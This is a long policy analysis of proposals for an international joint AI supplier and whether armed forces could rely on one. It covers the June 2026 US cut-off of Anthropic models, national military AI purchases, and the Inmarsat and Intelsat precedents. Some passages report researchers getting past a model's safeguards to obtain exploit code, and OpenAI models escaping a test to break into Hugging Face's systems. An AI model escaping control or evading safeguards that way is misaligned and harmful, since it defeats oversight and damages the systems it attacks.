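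In Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Belfield writes that users in member countries could send queries to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could then adapt the model. A defense ministry might qualify as such an agency, though he does not discuss this.

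### What the plans allow armed forces to do

Brundage says he is "not sure" how to handle military use, which he calls one of the hardest parts of his plan. One possibility he raises is to keep the project civilian and negotiate separate limits on less advanced military AI. Another is to let members do defensive military work inside the project and share the results widely, so that no one gains an offensive advantage.

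Hausenloy and colleagues do not address military use by members, an important gap in a plan that would outlaw every other source of advanced models. Petropoulos and colleagues recognize that research on cyber defense could also help attackers, so they would confine it to in-house teams with little outside contact. *CERN for AI*, a page by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists resilience against cyber, disinformation and terror threats among the project's aims. But there seems to be no rule on whether a member's armed forces could use the models.

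Forethought's 2025 report predicts that the military value of AGI will make the United States less willing to share, and suggests admitting only close intelligence partners or giving full access only to the founders. It also suggests that AI might monitor the base models to make sure nobody uses them for military purposes. The 2026 draft treaty has no clause on members' own defense work, though it promises countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That would presumably rule out using the models to invade such a country, but not to defend against missiles or analyze intelligence.

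Belfield assumes some military benefit, since in the F-35 program the United States gets first access and the largest gain in defense, but he doesn't say what allied forces could do with the models.

| Plan | Members | Weights | Members' military use | Frontier work outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | A growing coalition of countries and companies | Secure data centers; weaker versions spread more widely | Civilian project; defensive work a possibility | Contained mainly by the project's lead |
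| Petropoulos and colleagues | European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Published, licensed or kept in-house, depending on risk | No clear rule | Continues |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Open to all states | One secure facility | Not addressed | Illegal above a computing limit |
| Forethought (2026) | Nine founders; others may buy in | Encrypted and split among the founders | No clause on members' own defense work | Only with approval above a computing limit |
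| Belfield | United States, allies and companies | Central service, or copies for licensed bodies | No rules for allied forces | Drawn in through chip sales |

### Why states might want a joint supplier

The simplest argument is cost. In 2024 Belfield estimated that building the computing cluster for a frontier model costs about ten times as much as the training run, and that by 2030 the largest runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars. Few countries could pay for that alone. The policy writer Anton Leicht has discussed an allied frontier project that would cost about $500 billion, according to Reed, who interviewed him. Petropoulos and colleagues ask for €30 to €35 billion over three years for their European plan, most of it for data centers. Their project would therefore probably start behind the frontier, and they say only that it should be able to get there one day. An army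 that can already buy the best American models would gain little from a weaker joint one unless it feared losing access to the American ones.

That fear is the best reason for a military outside the United States to want a joint supplier. In Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the US government could not decrypt the weights without the agreement of at least five other founders. This would protect a European army against an American order much better than buying from two American companies would.

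The United States has cut off partners before. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Britain went on to build its own. Allies have more to bargain with this time, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip supply. But the East Asian countries depend on American military protection, so Belfield doubts that they could resist American pressure for long.

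In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls the debate over independent frontier AI "unserious", in part because nobody has worked out how to protect such a project from American pressure and voters' anger at the same time. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, recorded in June 2026, he says he would prefer middle powers to join the American-led supply chain and make themselves hard to replace. He regards a frontier model of their own as the only true hedge against that failing.

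For now, most governments are staying close to Washington. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, has 24 signatories, and the EU joined in June 2026 despite France's early opposition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that such countries follow Washington by default because they have not built a framework of their own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies instead. It also describes the opposite choice, committing fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. A country that did this would have to rely on the superpower to keep its promise.

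A joint project could also make models safer. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company today, and that companies rarely let rivals test their unreleased models. In a joint project, experts from different companies would look for each other's mistakes. This should appeal to militaries that worry about hidden behavior in models, because engineers from nine countries that don't fully trust each other would have good reason to check that none of the others had tampered with the model. In Forethought's draft, members would also set limits on the model's training so that it is not loyal to any one country or person.

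The last argument is that a joint project would frighten other countries less than a national one. Belfield thinks a rival would worry less about a surprise attack, because one leader could not easily persuade several governments and companies to join a secret plan. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start and how much computing it would use, and they could share some of this with outsiders. Brundage adds that as the joint project grew, rivals' military AI would make up a smaller share of the world's total, so countries would have less reason to spend heavily on their own. Both arguments are weaker if members can secretly adapt the finished model for war at home, because a rival might trust the training run and still fear what the members did afterward.

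### A rival with a vote

A military might accept all these arguments and still refuse to share a supplier with a country it may have to fight. For example, the navy that wants a daily summary of ship movements near a disputed port might refuse if the other country in the dispute also belonged to the joint project.

The rival could vote against releasing a new model that is better at tracking ships and cite safety as its reason, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. Brundage similarly warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint project and catch up. Belfield expects the United States to reject both consensus and one vote per country, because either could lead to deadlock or let the others outvote it.

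The rival might also learn what the navy needs. To get the kind of help the Pentagon gets by briefing its American suppliers, the navy would have to describe its problems to an organization that employs the rival's citizens. If the model ran on the supplier's computers, even a sudden rise in questions about one stretch of coast could reveal that the navy was planning something.

Finally, the rival could search its own copy of the weights for weaknesses, such as ways to paint or equip a ship so that the model mistook it for a fishing boat. Other models carry this risk too, since anyone can study an open-weight model and a rival can send questions to a commercial one. But every member of a joint project would have the base model, and the navy's adapted version would probably inherit some of its flaws.

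Keeping adversaries out, as Belfield proposes, makes all of this less likely but does not rule it out. He mentions Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. But Americans spied on the project too, so the United States could not have stopped the leaks by working alone.

### Ways to reassure a military

A copy of the model's weights on the military's own classified network would be the most useful protection. As with Claude Gov, the supplier could not see the navy's questions or switch the model off. The rival's vote would affect only future versions. If the navy's own engineers adapted the model, the navy would not have to explain its needs to anyone abroad.

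The other members might find this hard to accept. Belfield compares transferring weights to shipping enriched uranium to power plants, and proposes that an international agency make sure license holders do not copy the model or train it to do certain dangerous things. Armed forces want models to do some of those things, such as attacking computer networks. Few defense ministries would allow foreign inspectors onto a classified network, and without inspections the other members would have to take the ministry's word. Each extra copy of the weights would also be another target for theft.

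Forethought's safeguards have the opposite problem. Splitting the weights among the founders stops the United States from taking the model for itself, but it also stops any single military from running it alone. The plan also gives all the founding governments access to kill switches for the data centers. The Pentagon feared one company having that kind of power, and nine governments would have it if each founder could act alone. A military might use such a service for paperwork and training exercises, but it would be reckless to depend on it in a war that any founder opposed.

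A treaty could guarantee access by letting each member keep using any model it had already received, even during a dispute. That guarantee is much more convincing if the member's military already has the weights. Existing plans offer weaker guarantees. In Forethought's draft, outside countries keep their access while they are in good standing, which the members decide by a two-thirds vote. Petropoulos and colleagues would let members suspend or expel a country for serious breaches, including deliberate obstruction. That could deter a rival from voting in bad faith, but a majority could also use it against a country whose war it disliked.

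A military assessing the voting rules should look first at what happens when members disagree. Forethought would require a two-thirds majority to deploy a model or release its weights, so a deadlock would leave everyone with the old version. If members instead needed two thirds to withhold a model, a deadlock would allow the new one. That rule would suit militaries better, but it would make it harder for the project to block a dangerous model.

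Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15 percent, so Washington could settle ordinary questions alone. Under the plan's summary, major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four could block one. The draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could in principle outvote all the other founders on major decisions with enough support from later members. An allied defense ministry would want the treaty to include the condition.

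Belfield's partnership would avoid deadlock because the US government would make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. The Pentagon would probably find this the easiest plan to accept. Allied forces would gain little control beyond what they have as customers of American companies, unless a licensed body in their own country held the model weights. Some might still agree, since Britain relies on American Trident missiles for its nuclear submarines.

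A separate defense branch would let the main project stay civilian. The civilian staff would train a base model, and a second organization, with security-cleared staff and funding only from the countries that wanted it, would adapt the model for their armed forces. None of the five plans in the table fully describes such a branch. The closest are Brundage's suggestion of defensive work and the European plan's secure in-house teams. A branch would keep military requirements away from most of the project's staff, and members that opposed military work would not have to pay for it. But outsiders might stop believing that the project was civilian. Brundage already worries that security agencies could capture the project, or seem to, just by helping to protect it. A defense branch would also be incompatible with Forethought's idea of monitoring base models to keep them out of military use.

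## What militaries outside the United States have done

An allied defense ministry that buys American AI depends on the American government as well as on the company, because the supplier is subject to US law. The danger of this dependence was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those in allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's models.

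### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected organizations, which used it for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

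Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which the government did not publish. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was technically a licensing requirement, under which Anthropic needed a license before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

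The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small because several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China. Anthropic was not neutral, since it wanted its product back on the market.

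Mayer Brown calls the legal basis novel. Commerce relied partly on a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to every foreigner. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested otherwise. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. These legal doubts would have done little to protect a foreign military's access, because Anthropic began shutting the models down the day it received the order, before any court could rule.

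It is harder to establish which allied governments lost something they relied on. TechSpot reports that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, were cut off without warning. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to systems it was still evaluating. But a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

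The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But LeoDex, a little-known outlet, reports in *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* that the agency was still discussing terms and did not yet have active access. If so, ENISA lost the prospect of access before it could use the model.

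About 150 organizations in more than 15 countries belonged to the Glasswing program, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number of firms with access at about 200. Some National Security Agency analysts also lost access to Mythos 5 under the White House order, though they may have kept earlier versions.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain found their tools disabled. But Fable had been available for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it. It is also unclear whether any foreign armed force was using either model. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can cut off an ally's access to AI models, but much weaker evidence of how badly that would harm a military.

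Britain spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU lobbied too, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, linked the ban to defense, saying the most capable models now had uses in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

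Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, so neither model still needed an export license, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign members, and some American ones, had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic worked out wider access with the government.

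Fable returned slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the government. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Customers in Paris or Tokyo used the resulting model but had no part in the talks.

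A second American supplier would have offered little protection, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A copy of the model weights on a military's own network would have kept working, although the military might have needed a license for the next version.

British officials also became worried in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the AI Security Institute test it first, though similar American organizations got early access. The officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not explained its decision, and OpenAI had given the institute early access to GPT-6 Astra only a week before, so this one case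 is weak evidence of a trend.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A company can also cut off a foreign military on its own initiative. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

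Microsoft could enforce its rule because it hosted the unit's files. Smith said the reviewers had not looked at those files and had worked from Microsoft's own business records, which showed how much storage the customer was using and where. Anthropic has no comparable way to see what the Pentagon does with Claude Gov.

Microsoft's withdrawal was narrow, and it kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If that is right, Microsoft's rule caused the unit some trouble and lost it a supplier, but the unit looked for another American host instead of building a national substitute.

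That spring, Microsoft had promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. The promise offers some protection against an order like Lutnick's, but it doesn't protect a customer that Microsoft itself believes has broken its terms.

### France buys from a domestic company

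France began reducing its dependence on foreign AI well before either episode. In May 2024 it created AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency, to master the technology and "avoid dependence on other nations", as Airbus (2025) put it. In March 2025, AMIAD's director signed a protocol with Mistral, the leading French developer of language models. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces presented technological sovereignty as one of the protocol's aims.

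A three-year framework agreement with Mistral followed. France's armed forces ministry notified the company on 16 December 2025 and announced the agreement on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition. The armed forces and related public bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, may use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Marchandon's *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) quotes a statement that the models run "on France's own infrastructure".

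France therefore controls hosting and has jurisdiction over the company that trains the models. Its position with Mistral is close to the Pentagon's with OpenAI or Google, and a foreign government would find it much harder to interrupt France's access to Mistral's models than an online subscription to Claude. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *L'IA enjeux de défense* sets out the ministry's wider goal of independent and controlled access to data and models, with enough computing power for its most secret work.

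Most uses so far are quite ordinary. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and helping to run Pendragon, an experimental robotic unit. *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) also describes joint research on robotics and on models that run inside equipment.

Militaries also pay companies to build AI into weapons. On 10 December 2025, France's procurement agency awarded Airbus a contract worth up to €50 million to integrate AI into weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems. In May 2026, Airbus signed its own partnership with Mistral, which covers military aerospace among other areas (Airbus, 2026).

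The strongest models are American, so French officers who use Mistral's accept weaker models in exchange for national control. France also still depends partly on the United States, because Mistral trains its models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia.

A country without its own frontier AI company can contract with one in a neighboring country, as Luxembourg has done. Its defense ministry has a contract to bring the French company Mistral's tools into the Luxembourg Armed Forces, according to Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026). The supplier is still foreign, but it is under the jurisdiction of a fellow EU member.

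### Britain, NATO and Germany buy American products on conditions

Most of the United States' European allies have been stricter about where the servers are than about the supplier's nationality. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud hosted in Britain. The same month, it announced a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. That winter, the ministry awarded Palantir a three-year contract for its data-analysis software, worth about £240 million, without a competition.

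In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters but did not publish the price. In November, its communications agency signed a multi-million-dollar contract with Google Cloud for a training and analysis center in Poland. Google's product for such customers runs in the customer's own data center, disconnected from the internet and from Google. BWI, the company that handles IT for the German armed forces, had chosen the same product in May 2025 and planned to install it in its own buildings by the end of 2027.

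A disconnected cloud protects these customers against much of what happened in June 2026, because an American order to Google would not stop the machines. But they gave up control over updates, so a long American embargo would leave them with an aging system. Palantir's customers are probably even more exposed, as the Pentagon's experience with Maven suggests.

Some European intelligence agencies want more than local hosting. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June 2026 that it was dropping Palantir for a French company, ChapsVision, and Germany's has also changed vendors, according to the German Marshall Fund. The think tank expects Europe to move in phases, putting national security data on home-grown systems while businesses keep using American technology. It considers full independence neither achievable nor a practical goal.

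Britain has also put some money into domestic builders. *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), from the young British AI company Cosine, announced a coalition to design a national frontier model with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". The arms makers BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo and Thales UK joined it. The announcement was not a reaction to the cut-off, since Cosine made it on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported that the members signed memoranda of understanding that commit them to help design the model but not to buy it.

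The British government responded cautiously to the cut-off. In the Lords debate on 16 June, the minister pointed to £1.6 billion for AI, with £500 million for domestic AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. She argued that sovereignty is "not just about controlling AI models" and that Britain should make technologies nobody else can do without. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, replied that the institute could lead the training of a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions". The minister promised only to discuss the idea with her department.

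Her approach would give Britain more bargaining power, but it takes years, and in June 2026 Britain had too little to win an exemption. It is also a policy for the whole economy. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence has to run its systems, and it has chosen to rely on American software that it can keep in Britain.

Evidence from Asian allies is thinner. South Korea's government chose five domestic teams in August 2025 to build national models, and India has backed the company Sarvam for the same purpose. These civilian programs would make a domestic military model easier to build later, but they don't show that either country's armed forces have decided to use one.

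### China and the open-weight route

The Chinese military has gone furthest in using domestic models, though it had little choice. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips there. Chinese forces could in principle run American open-weight models, as researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army did with Llama, but they now have capable Chinese ones.

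In an investigation of military procurement records and patents published in October 2025, Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year by units of the People's Liberation Army that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. Tenders are requests and arms makers advertise, so this is better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has in service.

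China's military has not secured a domestic supply of computing power. Reuters found that researchers tied to the armed forces still mentioned Nvidia chips in their patents and papers, though it could not tell whether they had bought the chips before the United States restricted exports. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group that studies Chinese-language sources, told Reuters that military contractors increasingly claimed to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips.

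China both builds its own AI models and uses open-weight ones. A Chinese military unit that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights doesn't need the company's help. If DeepSeek objected to a use, the Chinese government would have far stronger means of compelling it than Hegseth had with Anthropic.

Other countries can use open-weight models without having a national developer. Singapore's civilian national AI program already builds on Qwen, according to RUSI. Countries that do this give up some capability, and the British and American government testing bodies measured the loss in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, describe the results in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

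The testers put Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. On average, Kimi reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the strongest closed models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi never achieved the most serious type of break-in, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times.

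The gap was real, but an army that could run Kimi on its own machines would still have had a useful tool. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from those models. A Western military would also have to worry about hidden flaws in a Chinese model. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on such models "for obvious reasons".

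| Case | Dates and published sums | Control sought | What the buyer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, with Mistral | Protocol in March 2025; three-year agreement from December 2025 | Hosting, and a supplier under French law | Some quality |
| China, with DeepSeek | Tenders in 2025 | Nearly all layers | Easy access to the best chips |
| Open-weight model from abroad | Singapore's civilian program | Possession, hosting and retraining | Some capability, and certainty about how the publisher trained it |
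| Britain, with Google and Palantir | £400 million and about £240 million, from 2025 | Hosting in Britain | Control of updates and of the supplier |
| NATO, with Palantir and Google | March and November 2025; sums not published in full | Hosting on its own sites | Control of updates and of the supplier |
| German armed forces, with Google | May 2025, running to the end of 2027 | Hosting in BWI's data centers | Control of updates and of the supplier |
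| Luxembourg, with Mistral | In place by April 2026 | A supplier under the law of an EU neighbor | Jurisdiction, and some quality |

### Fear of a cut-off or dislike of limits

The Pentagon turned Anthropic away because it disliked the company's limits on how its AI could be used. The Pentagon had little reason to fear that a foreign government would cut off its access. Other militaries could have either concern, and would buy different things depending on which one they had.

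A ministry that mainly disliked use limits would study the supplier's usage policy. It would accept an American company that allowed all lawful uses, and would care little where the servers were. If a ministry instead feared losing access, the location of the servers and the nationality of the supplier would matter to it even if the usage policy had no restrictions.

European purchases seem to be driven much more by a desire for national control than by objections to suppliers' use limits. Britain, NATO and Germany all wanted hosting under local control. France chose a French company and put its models on French machines. The French intelligence service is far more likely to have dropped Palantir because the company is American than because of use limits, since Palantir is not known for restricting what intelligence agencies do.

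But the fear cannot be very strong in Britain or at NATO. Both signed contracts with American companies for systems they would struggle to replace, and both seem to consider an American embargo unlikely enough to risk. They bought protection against a sudden interruption, such as the 18-day controls of June 2026, but not against a long one.

Clear examples of customers disliking suppliers' limits are rare, and in the two best, the customer had already run into a limit. One is the Israeli unit. The other is civilian and happened in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyze the attack with American frontier models, but the safety filters could not distinguish the engineers from attackers and blocked the work. The engineers switched to a Chinese open-weight model on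 their own machines, according to informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*.

Both customers found a supplier or a downloadable model without the limit instead of building their own, probably because that was quick and cheap. This suggests that use limits lead customers to switch, while the fear of being cut off by a foreign government gives them a reason to pay for a domestic alternative, since every supplier in the foreign country poses the same risk.

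This evidence is biased, though, because a minister can more easily complain in parliament about dependence on Washington than about a supplier's refusal to help with surveillance. Disputes over such refusals usually stay hidden in confidential contracts, and Unit 8200's arrangement became public only because journalists reported it. Militaries therefore probably object to suppliers' limits more often than is publicly known, even if fear of dependence on Washington better explains the largest purchases.

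Commercial interests make it harder to tell how far concern about national control explains these decisions. Mistral and Cosine profit when governments worry about American suppliers, and the British government's AI fund has invested in Cosine. Google sells its disconnected cloud as "sovereign" to customers with the same worry. Palantir's partnership with Britain came with a promise of investment, which would have appealed to ministers regardless of their views on national control. A government that wants to subsidize its own technology industry can also justify the subsidy as a security measure.

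France created its agency two years before the June directive and signed with Mistral six months before it, so the directive cannot explain either decision. Cosine's coalition also predates the directive. The British money that the minister listed four days after the cut-off was for existing plans. The events of June mainly strengthened the argument for spending more, because supporters of national models could now point to an actual cut-off. RUSI expects the episode to increase the push toward national and open-weight models, which is plausible but will take more than a few months to show up in contracts.

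Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that make the models, run models on domestic machines, keep open-weight models as a hedge and pool resources with neighbors. They think most states can control how they use a model but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training one. Britain and Germany are already doing something close to this, but their agreements are with companies, which cannot promise that the US government will not interfere.

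A joint supplier could offer that missing promise. It would be most useful to Britain and Germany, whose forces already accept foreign software when they can host it themselves. It would be less useful to France, which has a domestic supplier it can direct and would have to give up some of that control in exchange for a vote.

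## Earlier international suppliers that militaries used: Inmarsat, Intelsat and Galileo

Armed forces have relied on internationally governed suppliers, even in wartime, although sharing a system this way means giving up some control of it in exchange for a vote. Intelsat and Inmarsat, two organizations that governments created by treaty, ran satellites that carried military communications for years before both became private companies around 2000. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, is under civilian control but has an encrypted signal that armed forces may use.

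### Inmarsat and "peaceful purposes"

Inmarsat started in 1979 to give ships a dependable way to communicate, especially in emergencies. Its convention, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1979), requires the organization to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". It does not define "peaceful", so governments and lawyers had to interpret the word.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the meaning of "peaceful" throughout the Cold War. *The New Space Age* explains that the United States took it to mean non-aggressive, while the Soviet Union took it to mean non-military. Under the Soviet interpretation, a warship could not use a peaceful satellite even to order spare parts. The American interpretation has prevailed in space law. *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003) bases that interpretation on the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense.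 A country with that right may presumably keep armed forces ready to exercise it, and those forces need to communicate.

Inmarsat's general counsel, Auckenthaler, wrote in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (1995) that the organization used to bar ships involved in armed conflict from using its system, except for distress calls and other humanitarian purposes. It later decided that forces acting under the UN Security Council could use the system too, even while fighting.

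The new rule was still narrower than the American reading, under which "peaceful" only meant "non-aggressive" and a country defending itself would not need the Security Council's approval. Inmarsat may have preferred a UN mandate because anyone can check whether one exists, while both sides in a war usually claim self-defense. But the rule also gave the Council's five permanent members a veto over whose wartime use was acceptable, so a military that expected to fight without UN backing could not safely plan to rely on Inmarsat.

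In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had the Council's authorization. US forces used Inmarsat to supplement their own ultra-high-frequency satellites, according to *Tactical Satellite Orbital Simulation and Requirements Study* (Bedrosian, Cesar and colleagues, 1993), a RAND study for the US Army. In 1995 Auckenthaler still called the new interpretation recent, so the coalition may have used the system in combat before Inmarsat's lawyers had agreed that this was allowed.

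Inmarsat also left much of the enforcement to its member governments, which had to make sure that their signatories, the telecommunications bodies they had appointed to the organization, kept to the convention. Gantt points out that the navies' use of the system is evidence of how governments understood the peaceful-purposes clause. IMSO, the treaty body that succeeded the original organization, now supervises satellite safety services for ships. It must also act "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but unlike the original organization, it does not own the satellites (IMSO, 2024).

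### Intelsat's votes and its military exception

Intelsat carried telephone calls, television and data between continents. It began as an American project. Congress created the company Comsat in 1962, and the United States then formed Intelsat with ten other nations, according to the National Academies' *The Navy and Satellite Communications*.

Intelsat's voting rules at first protected American control. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), which took effect in August 1964, gave members votes in proportion to their share of the costs. Comsat had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat could therefore win an ordinary vote alone, as long as enough other members attended. Major decisions, such as the type of satellite or the budget, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of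 the largest member's. New members could take no more than 17 percent, which would have left Comsat with just over half. Comsat also managed the satellites. The Pentagon therefore had little reason to fear that foreign members would outvote Comsat. The AI proposal modeled on Intelsat would give the United States a similar share, 52 percent.

Under the permanent treaty, the United States accepted less control over Intelsat, a system its armed forces used. Governments signed the treaty in August 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), based votes on how much each member used the satellites and capped each governor's share on the board at 40 percent. If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed either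 at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three, whatever their share. A governor with 40 percent could block the first kind of majority but could not block the second alone.

The Intelsat treaty allowed "specialized" services, such as navigation, weather observation and space research, only "other than for military purposes". It put no such limit on public services, which included telephone calls, data transmission and leased circuits. An army could therefore lease a circuit from Intelsat and send any messages over it, though it could not get a military navigation service. Gantt infers that the members did not mean to exclude non-aggressive military traffic from the public service. The inference is reasonable, since the drafters explicitly excluded military use of specialized services. He adds that a stricter rule would have been very hard to enforce,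 because in practice nobody could tell government messages from private ones.

The United States planned from the start to have its own military satellites as well as the shared Intelsat system. The 1962 law that created Comsat allowed separate systems for "unique governmental needs", and Article XIV of the permanent Intelsat treaty exempted facilities that members used solely for national security. Intelsat's first satellite was launched in April 1965. Between 1966 and 1968 the Pentagon launched 26 simple satellites of its own, as Bedrosian and colleagues describe, and used them to link Southeast Asia with Hawaii and Washington during the Vietnam War. Britain and NATO also had military systems.

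### Panama and the Gulf

US forces came to use the shared Intelsat system heavily. Before the invasion of Panama in December 1989, they had 37 voice and data channels on Intelsat and 29 on the Defense Satellite Communications System (DSCS), the Pentagon's main satellite network.

The military needed far more satellite capacity in the Gulf War. According to Bedrosian and colleagues, the DSCS satellites serving the region carried 4.54 megabits per second in August 1990 and more than 38 within about a month. One satellite was full, and the military could not get all the extra capacity it asked for. Intelsat helped to fill the gap.

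| Date | DSCS, megabits per second | Intelsat, megabits per second | Intelsat's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 1990 | 36.22 | 12.35 | 25% |
| 28 December 1990 | 44.60 | 29.24 | 40% |
| 15 January 1991 | 67.65 | 30.82 | 31% |
| 3 March 1991 | 67.65 | 31.39 | 32% |

Intelsat's share fell in January because the Pentagon had moved a reserve satellite from the Western Pacific to a position near the crowded satellite. The Pentagon owned the reserve satellite, so it could move it in an emergency without having to ask an operator, as a customer would. Britain also offered capacity on its own military satellites.

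DSCS mainly served commanders within the war zone, through 110 terminals. Intelsat used six terminals for high-capacity links back to the United States, and RAND credits it with most of this long-distance traffic. A US Air Force history, *Increasing Reliance on Space Systems in Combat*, seems to contradict RAND, crediting DSCS with 84 percent of the long-distance communications that operations required in the super-high-frequency band. The two sources may be counting different traffic, since RAND's figures probably leave out intelligence traffic and the Air Force's cover a single band. Both agree that DSCS was essential, and on RAND's figures the war would have been difficult to run without Intelsat.

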